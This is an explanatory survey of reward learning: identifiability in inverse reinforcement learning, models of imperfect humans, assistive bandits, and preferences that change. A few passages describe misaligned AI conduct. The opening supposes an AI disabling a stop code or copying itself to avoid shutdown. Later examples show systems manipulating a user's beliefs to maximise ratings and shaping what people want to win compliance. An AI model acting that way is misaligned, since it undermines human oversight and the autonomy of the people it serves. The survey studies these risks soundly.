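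His practical demands in late 2026 therefore don't rely on the machine deferring to people. He told ERR that people can't stop an advanced AI system by pulling a plug, and that a working off switch would need a cryptographic stop code that the system could not crack, disable or delete by copying itself. Like Carey's verified module, the code is meant to work even if the system's beliefs about the reward are wrong. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared AI with aeroplanes and medicines, and said that developers should have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it.

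## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the reward (2015 to 2026)

A robot that maximises the human's reward relies on an estimate of that reward, which it forms by watching what she does. Even if she knows exactly what she wants, many reward functions may fit her behaviour. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. A learner's prospects of getting close to the true reward are fairly good if its model of the human is right, and very poor if it has no idea how she plans.

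### Different rewards, same choices

Suppose the cyclist's ride to work has two stages. At home she turns left towards the main road or right towards the canal path, and then she rides the rest of the way. Turning is worth nothing to her, the main road is worth −20 and the canal path −15. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left yields 0.9 × −20 = −18 in total, and turning right yields 0.9 × −15 = −13.5. A second reward function gives the same totals:

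| | Turning left | Main road | Total | Turning right | Canal path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −20 | −18 | 0 | −15 | −13.5 |
| Altered reward | 0 | −20 | −18 | 18 | −35 | −13.5 |

The altered reward describes someone who loves turning right and hates the canal path. She would still make the same choices as the real cyclist, whether she always picks the better route or follows the Boltzmann rule, because both rules depend only on the total reward of each route.

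This change is an example of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 20 on the canal path and 0 everywhere else. The cyclist gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 when she reaches the path and loses 20 when she leaves it, and after discounting the two cancel. For any journey, the total changes only by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that no amount of Boltzmann-rational behaviour can distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions.

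### What one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains. As in the machine-learning version of the Boltzmann rule, their demonstrator receives a bonus for varying her choices. The learner knows her whole policy π, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor and the size of the bonus, λ. They proved that the learner can pick any number v(s) for the value of each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both these values and her behaviour:

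f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The probabilities of the 4 actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 altogether. That leaves 10 free, one for each state. The learner can tell how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of the difference comes at once and how much comes later.

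A perfect demonstrator would reveal even less, because she would take the canal path every morning whether she preferred it by 1 or by 100. A Boltzmann-rational cyclist with β = 0.2 takes it on 55% of mornings in the first case and practically every morning in the second, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she errs. Skalse and colleagues found the same when people compare recorded behaviours, since unlimited noisy comparisons can reveal the size of the rewards but error-free ones reveal only their order. They warn that this depends on the precise form of the noise. The learner also has to know β, because doubling every reward and halving β would leave the cyclist's choices unchanged.

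### Watching the same person in two environments

The learner can narrow down the reward much further with a second record, from someone who discounts the future differently. Suppose another cyclist has the same reward function but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the true reward, she prefers the canal path by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and takes it on 62% of mornings. Under the altered reward, she would prefer it by 18 − 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 and take it on 89%. The learner can therefore use her choices to tell the two rewards apart, which was impossible with the first cyclist's choices alone.

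Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour observed under two different discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect what an agent does in their setting. They contrast this with earlier work by Amin and colleagues, in which demonstrators never err, so the scale of the reward can't be determined either.

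Two environments are not always different enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators.

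Environments that barely pass such a test are of little practical use. To find how much better the canal ride is than the main-road ride, the learner divides the change in the cyclists' preferences by the change in the discount factor. If each preference estimate can be off by up to 0.5, the answer can be off by up to 2.5 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but by up to 10 with 0.9 and 0.8, which is twice the true difference of 5.

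Alternatively, the learner can assume that the reward depends only on the state, as Ng and Russell did. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment may then be enough, provided the demonstrator's actions have varied enough effects and the states do not fall into separate groups that she visits in a fixed order. For example, if she always alternates between home and work and the discount factor is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for home and subtracting 10 from the reward for work does not change her choices.

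### Reusing the reward somewhere new

This ambiguity does not matter if the learner only has to act well in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy has the same optimal policies there. The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change.

Suppose the council rebuilds the junction so that turning left now leads to the canal path and turning right to the main road. A learner that has attached the altered rewards to the turns still gives turning right a reward of 18. It calculates 18 − 18 = 0 for turning right and 0.9 × −35 = −31.5 for turning left, so it takes the main road, whereas the cyclist would have turned left.

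Attaching the 18 to arriving at the canal path instead would help, because shaping of this kind preserves the best policy in any environment with the same discount factor. But the learner has never seen anyone turn left and arrive at the canal path, and it cannot tell from its data what reward that should get.

Random outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose a gate on the canal path is open on half of all mornings, and the cyclist can't see it until she gets there. Riding through the open gate is worth −10 and detouring around the closed one is worth −20, so the path averages −15. Values of −30 and 0 would give the same average and lead to the same choices. Once the council removes the gate, the path's true reward is −10, but a learner that had inferred −30 would avoid the path.

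Skalse and colleagues proved a very general version of this. Some actions have different possible outcomes, or different probabilities of those outcomes, in the new environment than in the old one. Whatever average rewards are chosen for these actions in the new environment, some reward function gives exactly those averages and still fits all the old behaviour. The proof requires a reward function that can depend on where an action leads. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the learner cannot shift value between outcomes in this way but must still deal with shaping.

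Real data add further sources of error. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people travel and warn that a reward that reproduces current behaviour may poorly predict the effects of a toll or a road closure. A flexible reward function can absorb factors other than preferences, such as congestion or unavailable routes. If someone locks the canal gate every weekday and the data don't record this, the learner will assign the canal route a low reward, as if cyclists disliked it. Tran, Bui and Mai found little evidence so far from actual interventions or from transfers to other road networks.

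In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. This suits settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. The learner first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the demonstrator's choices would reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain, taking into account how much those weights matter for acting well. For the cyclist, an environment that varied traffic and distance separately would be more useful than one in which the longer route always had less traffic by the same amount.

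The paper proves that after n rounds, the loss from acting on the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In environments outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations are added. The learner also has to know the demonstrator's β. If its value for β is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour departs from the assumed model.

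### When the learner does not know how the human plans

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the learner even more information in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. The learner only has to find a reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano argued that this is still hard because people make mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them.

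Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about a similar concern. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's entire policy and must infer both the reward function and the planner.

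If the cyclist takes the canal path every morning, at least three pairs explain it:

- She dislikes traffic and chooses the route with the most reward.
- She enjoys traffic and long rides, and chooses the route with the least reward.
- She has no preferences at all and takes the canal path out of habit.

The same construction works for any policy. If a planner p turns R into her policy, then a planner that does the opposite of p turns −R into the same policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs her policy fits every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour rules out no reward function without assumptions about the planner.

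Watching her in more environments helped with shaping, but it may not help here, because the reversed pair can reverse her planning in every environment. The difference matters a great deal when a robot acts on the inferred reward. The cyclist's reversed reward counts every minute of riding as a gain and every minute in traffic as a further gain, so a robot that maximised it would keep her riding in rush-hour traffic for as long as possible.

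Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about how much the robot could lose. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which the robot loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. The robot cannot rule out this reward function, because every reward function fits the human's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

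Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a few extra lines of code. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
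2. The habit explanation consists of the policy and a reward of zero, so its program is hardly longer than this minimum.
3. A pair that matches our own judgements about the person has to say more, for instance which of her choices are biases and which reflect what she wants. They argue that this makes it more complex.
4. The reversed version of that pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

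A learner that looks for the simplest pair will therefore tend to favour the habit over the reasonable explanation, and simplicity gives it almost no basis for preferring the reasonable explanation to its opposite. The argument isn't fully formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the correct pair.

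### Can a modest assumption break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim that people's preferences are unknowable. People routinely judge each other to be irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. One reply to the theorem is that a very modest normative assumption is enough, such as that people generally do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random.

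This assumption does rule out the cyclist's reversed reward. In a single choice between routes, the Boltzmann rule depends only on β times the value of each route, so a cyclist with β = −0.2 and reversed rewards behaves exactly like one with β = 0.2 and ordinary rewards. Learners that use the Boltzmann rule already make this modest assumption, because they take β to be positive. They also rule out pure habit, because a cyclist with no preferences would choose at random under this rule.

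However, the assumption does not settle which of several ordinary explanations is right. Suppose the cyclist's penalty for traffic, w, is 1, as in the original example with 10 minutes on the main road and 15 on the canal path, but she is optimistic and always expects only 5 of the 10 minutes on the main road to be in heavy traffic. Both routes then seem worth −15 to her, so she takes each on half of all mornings. A learner that assumes her expectations are accurate infers that w = 0.5, and observing more mornings only makes it more certain. Because both routes are worth the same at that w, the learner might well send her down the main road, which is really worth −20 to her.

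To get w right, the learner needs a more specific assumption, in this case that she underestimates traffic by half. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions two findings that support this. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a learner that knows how a demonstrator is irrational can sometimes infer the reward better from that demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one.

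Psychology can supply some of these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. Its program trains several planners that share one reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead, then learns how to combine them in each situation. In a simulated street-crossing task with 52 participants, the program predicted 64.7% of actions correctly, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a simulated highway task with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

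These results are good evidence that the program models human planning better, but not direct evidence that it found the participants' true rewards, since Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair would predict every action equally well. The inferred reward was also consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the planner.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

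No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues studied this question for learners that estimate the reward weights by maximum likelihood. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

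Their first result is negative. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a human whose behaviour is as close as you like to the learner's model in every state. The learner still gets this human's reward weights badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Each demonstration is the action this human was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky demonstrations.

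The construction works because a single steering angle is an infinitely small part of the range of possible angles. Suppose the demonstrations include an angle of exactly 12.31 degrees. The constructed human has a tall, extremely narrow spike of probability at that angle. The spike hardly affects the overall divergence from the model, but it completely changes how the learner ought to interpret the demonstration. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, since she would favour one exact angle while avoiding those right next to it.

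Their second result is positive, and relies on a condition called strong log-concavity. It roughly means that as the reward for something rises, people's preferences do not switch back and forth. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition, the average squared error in the reward weights is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the human and the model

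where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The average covers only the states that the human actually visits and her true reward, so the model may be wrong about situations that never arise.

The example of the optimistic cyclist shows that the bound is useful when the learner's model is nearly right, but can be uninformative when the model is further off. Assume that w is between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2. If she expects 9 of the 10 minutes on the main road to be in heavy traffic, the learner infers w = 0.9 instead of 1. The squared error is 0.01, and the bound is 0.013. If she expects only 5, the squared error is 0.25, but the bound is about 1.2, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the largest possible squared error.

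Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on small grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, either with simulated biases or with demonstrations by real people. But the condition can also fail in ordinary problems, including a simple navigation task that they describe.

The guarantee for the reward weights also does not extend to the performance of an agent that uses them, because in some new environments even a tiny error in the weights would have a large effect. It holds only if a single set of weights fits the human's behaviour, which excludes ambiguities such as reward shaping.

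Ambiguity and errors in the human model can make each other worse. Suppose the learner assumes that the two-stage cyclist has a discount factor of 0.89, when it is really 0.9. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 894.5 for turning right, −1,020 for the canal path, 0 for turning left and −20 for the main road. With a discount factor of 0.89, the canal route's total reward is 4.5 higher, which matches her choice. With her real discount factor, the main road route's total is 5.5 higher, so an error of 0.01 is enough to reverse the preference. A learner with a prior for small rewards would avoid such absurdly large ones, but only because of the prior. Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied the two problems together, for example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

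### Learning from people who are all imperfect

A learner can rely on a limit to how much demonstrators' mistakes reduce their performance, instead of modelling the mistakes in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far she falls short of the best possible performance. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their bounds, and discards the rest.

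Suppose two cyclists share the same reward, with w = 0.7, so the main road is worth −17 and the canal path −15. The first takes the main road on 80% of mornings and loses 1.6 on average compared with always taking the canal path. The second takes the canal path on 80% of mornings and loses 0.4, so neither is optimal. If the learner knows that the first loses at most 2 on average, it can infer that w is no more than 0.75, since a stronger dislike of traffic would push her loss above 2. If it also knows that the second loses at most 1, it can infer that w is at least 0.375. Together, these bounds place w between 0.375 and 0.75.

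The paper proves that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards if the bounds are true. A new demonstrator will shrink the set if she spends enough time on things that no one else has done and her bound is tight enough. The remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes together rule out enough wrong rewards. The paper also constructs cases in which a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both infer a wrong reward, and the error does not shrink as the data improve. In experiments on grid worlds and language model training, the new method did better than these alternatives.

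The method does not remove every ambiguity. A reward function that gives everything the same number satisfies all the bounds, just as the all-zero reward satisfied Ng and Russell's condition, so the learner needs another rule to choose among the remaining rewards. The method also depends on the bounds being right. If someone says that the first cyclist loses at most 1, but she actually loses 1.6, the learner infers that w is at most 0.625 and rules out the true value.

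In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the bounds are normative assumptions. They rule out the cyclists' reversed reward because, under it, the second cyclist would lose 1.6 a morning by avoiding traffic, which is more than her bound of 1. But the demonstrations can't provide the bounds. Someone has to judge how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, and that requires some idea of what the person wants.

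## When the human does not know her own reward (2016 to 2026)

The person herself may have only a rough idea of what she wants. Suppose an assistant asks what she really wants, and she answers "money". It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. She might want money for its own sake, or she might want what money usually brings, such as security and respect, and never have had a reason to distinguish the two.

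A robot that assumes she knows her own reward will soon stop asking. If it initially considers both possibilities equally likely and expects her to answer correctly 95% of the time, her first answer makes it 95% sure that she wants money for its own sake, and her second makes it 99.7% sure. It may then increase her bank balance at the expense of everything else.

Another robot might treat her preferences as partial, because she formed them in ordinary situations where money and its benefits go together. It expects her to say "money" whether she values money itself or only its benefits. If it puts the chance of that answer at 95% in one case and 90% in the other, her two answers leave it only 53% sure of the first case. It can learn more by asking about a situation where money doesn't bring its usual benefits, such as whether she would accept a fortune if she could never spend it and would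 lose all her friends.

In an assistance game, the human observes the reward parameter θ at the start, which seems to commit the robot to the first approach. But a designer could keep the game and let θ stand for what the human would want after thinking it through. The human model would then describe how a person with an incomplete view of θ answers questions. The robot that keeps asking already works this way.

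This makes the robot's task harder, because it has to track her beliefs about θ as well as what θ might be. Someone also has to supply the right model of the human, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't be learned from behaviour alone. And the approach assumes that there is a fact about what she would want after thinking it through, which some researchers doubt.

### False beliefs and temptation

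Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extended the human model to cover two kinds of mistake. Their agents can hold false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open, and can change their preferences as a reward gets closer. The change comes from hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

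In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Suppose k = 1 and the two places have the following rewards, chosen here for illustration.

| | Donut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 10 | 5 |
| Reward one step later | −6 | 5 |
| Value when she sets out (3 and 5 steps away) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
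| Value at the donut shop's door (0 and 2 steps away) | 7.0 | 2.9 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out and the donuts when she reaches the shop. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she does not foresee the change. Beth, a "sophisticated" agent, does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that allows only for random errors has trouble explaining Alice's walk, because an identical donut shop is closer to her starting point and she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along.

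Their program infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make random errors together. Given data on one agent who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route, it assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this does not show that most people would agree. Another experiment gave clearer support. In it, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then rated possible explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. The agents were imaginary, so the program's answers could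 be compared only with other people's judgements.

The "ignorant" agents in the title are ignorant about the world. Alice knows what donuts and the café are worth to her, even though she fails to predict what she will choose.

A designer who adds biases to the human model one by one may also miss some. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour a more general assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A learner that assumes this gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, so a quick answer of "money" would get little weight. They suggest that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but it would do so by adding a normative assumption that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

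### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the assumption that the human knows her reward. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, known as arms, and each arm pays out at random at its own unknown rate. In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the payouts she has seen so far.
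2. The robot pulls either that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot does not see the payout.

The human can therefore learn from experience, but the robot can learn only from her requests. Chan and colleagues compare this to a robot helping someone organise her desk while she is still trying out arrangements.

A robot can easily help a human who already knows which arm is best. As long as she requests that arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most. Chan and colleagues proved that, under this rule, the average total reward lost stays limited however long the game lasts. The rule can fail badly when she is still learning which arm is best.

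Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and each otherwise gives 0. The human tries each arm once, then always asks for the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A gives 0 and B gives 1 on these first tries. A's average then remains at 0 while B's stays above 0, so she asks for B forever and gets an average of 0.2 less reward per round than she would from A.

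The robot sees one request for A, then only requests for B. Suppose it knows that one arm pays out at a rate of 0.7 and the other at 0.5, but not which is which. If it assumes that the human knows which arm is better and asks for it 90% of the time, each request for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 9. After one request for A and 11 for B, the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or more than 3 billion to 1, in favour of B, the worse arm.

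A robot that models her learning takes into account that one lucky payout can start such a run. If she tosses a coin whenever the averages are equal, the probability of the run is about 20% if A is better and 41% if B is better, so the robot assigns only a 67% probability to B being better. Further requests for B add almost no evidence, because she would keep asking for B whichever is better.

But instead of only watching, this robot can pull each arm 100 times, regardless of what she asks for. Her averages then become reliable, and her next request will be for the better arm with a probability of more than 99%. The experiment loses about 20 in reward. Giving her B for 1,000 rounds would lose 200 if A is better, or about 65 on average given the robot's uncertainty about which arm is better.

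Chan and colleagues proved that this approach works whenever the human asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. The robot tries every arm at ever longer intervals and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, even if she would never have explored enough on her own. They also proved that a robot can keep losing reward forever if it only copies her most frequent request.

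### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

A person who follows the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule asks for the same arm again if it just gave a reward, and for a different one if it did not. In the example, acting alone, she would choose arm A in 62.5% of rounds and average a reward of 0.625 per round, compared with 0.7 for someone who always chose A. She never settles on the better arm, so the gap between their total rewards keeps growing.

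With a robot's help, the same person can do as well as the best possible learner. After the robot pulls A, she asks for A again if it paid out and for B if it did not. The robot can work out every payout from her requests and use the best strategy available to a player who sees the payouts directly. But the greedy learner who is stuck on B asks for B whatever it pays, so the robot learns nothing about the latest payout from her requests.

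Chan and colleagues also proved that no robot can reliably find the best arm unless the human's requests carry enough information about it. With N arms and a probability f that the robot pulls a wrong one, her requests must contain at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. For four arms and a 10% error rate, this comes to 0.8 bits.

They tested the theory in simulations with four arms, 50 rounds and five ways of learning. For each way of learning, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. They also trained a robot for a human who already knows the best arm and makes only random errors, then paired that robot with the same five learners. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

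| How the human learns | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she knows the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be good, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
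| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the human already knew how rewarding each arm was, four of the five learners did worse with its help than alone. A robot with the right model of the learner helped all except the near-optimal one, who had little to gain. She did slightly worse with help because the robot was imperfectly trained. It could have matched her unassisted result by following her requests. With help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner earned 3.5 less than she would have by always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best unassisted learner.

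The humans in these experiments were all simulated by simple programs, and the robot often did harm when its model of their learning was wrong. The experiments did not test how real people learn, and whether such a robot would help them depends on that.

Correcting a person's bias does not always help her either. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a human who avoids risk too much and a robot that knows this. Where the riskier arm was better, the pair averaged 84.1 points and the human alone 82.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unbiased player averaged 100.4. Where the safer arm was better, the pair did significantly worse than the human alone, averaging 159.2 compared with 161.4, because the robot had corrected a bias that happened to be useful.

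### What an observer can learn from a learner

In May 2026, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked how much an observer can infer if it only watches someone learn and never intervenes. They extend the problem from bandits to tasks with many states, and they consider two models of the person:

- A no-regret learner may make many mistakes at first, but her average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero.
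- A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of how good each action is, and these estimates approach the truth.

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by predicting that her last action is best. Each wrong prediction repeats a mistake she made one step earlier. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acted on these predictions would lose at most 1 more than she does, because it has no earlier action to copy on its first step. If she loses 100 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most 101. In a task with several states, the observer predicts her last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

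This result assumes that she eventually learns what is good for her. The greedy learner stuck on arm B loses 0.2 per round forever, so she is not a no-regret learner, and an observer that copied her would be stuck too.

The observer also cannot count on learning more than which action is best. A no-regret learner who chooses A every time may strongly prefer it or be indifferent between A and the alternatives. Ng and Russell found the same ambiguity in optimal behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can recover the whole reward function from every no-regret learner.

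A Boltzmann learner's choices reveal more about the rewards, because her errors show how strong her preferences are, as the cyclist's did. Suppose that A always gives a reward of 0.7, B always gives 0.5 and β = 5. Once she has learned these values, she chooses A 73% of the time. An observer that knows β can use how often she chooses each option to calculate the difference in reward as log(0.73/0.27)/5, or about 0.2. To find the rewards themselves, it also needs to know their sum.

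Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that counting works even while she is still learning. The average error in the predicted rewards shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices, though the guarantee is weaker if she rarely tries some option. For tasks with several states, they proved a similar result for Q, the total value of each action, with more weight on the states she visits often. Choosing B 27% of the time makes her choices informative, but it also loses her about 0.05 in reward per step for ever.

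Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two of their claims as conjectures. They suspect that some method can predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error, measured by KL divergence, that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. One conjecture covers a single repeated choice, and the other covers tasks with several states. If they are true, the observer could also find a Boltzmann learner's best action with a similar guarantee. They also leave open whether their results extend to random payouts, like those in the bandit problem.

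### Preferences that change

A robot that makes someone try new arms changes what she knows, but not the arms' payout rates. Real preferences change over time, and an AI system can influence how. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a dynamic reward MDP, in which the reward function depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change these, whereas θ in an assistance game stays fixed.

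In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob hates them and values being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. If he rates each one at the time, the total after three is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of these ratings will convert him. Yet the original Bob would never want to be shown such material, even if he became a believer.

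The system therefore needs a rule about whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, six of which appear below.

| Whose judgement the system follows | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | It can gain by making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead | It ignores what he wanted earlier |
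| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep an existing believer convinced | It can lock in old preferences |
| Bob's as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | It cannot help people improve on that development |
| One reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | They have to justify the choice |
| All possible Bobs', none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Leaves him alone | It may rule out every useful action |

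Another objective forbids the system from influencing preferences at all, which left it with nothing to do in most of the examples. The last makes the system ignore the future, so it would still show people clickbait that pleases them now but loses their trust later.

Acting on someone's initial wishes can also lead him to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original reward function would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

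Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world, or learning more about him, would not settle which version of Bob the system should serve. Their analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function he could have and how each action would change him. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

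### Preferences that people construct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. Suppose a woman has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. In their model, she evaluates each option separately for freedom and security, then weighs the two values against each other, as far as she can, and decides.

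The human may be unable to compare two options. She then prefers neither, but does not consider them equally good. No single reward function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

IRL can represent several values as a weighted sum of features. Freedom and security, for example, would be two features, and the weights would describe how she trades them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but think it leaves out too much. It assumes that she always has such weights, and the weights do not explain why she makes a particular trade-off, which a learner may need to know to predict her view of a new option. Many values are also hard to treat as measurable features. To judge whether an action was helpful to someone, for instance, one has to work out what that person was trying to do.

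Their proposal can still use tools from reinforcement learning, such as a separate reward function for each value. They say a learner could in principle infer a person's values by working backwards through the three stages, much as IRL infers rewards from actions. But they warn that decisions alone may not contain enough information, and suggest that language models could help because they have learned from text how people use words like "helpful".

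A defender of assistance games could also let θ describe the woman's values and how she weighs them, instead of her finished preferences. She could not report θ directly, but she would reveal it as she made up her mind. This works well if she would reach the same conclusion however the robot raised the question. But if the order or wording of its questions affects what she ends up wanting, the robot is partly creating the preferences it is trying to learn.

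The robot that asked about money faces the same difficulty. Its question about losing her friends may uncover a concern she already had, or make friendship seem more important than it would have otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) raises this problem for AI systems in general, arguing that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

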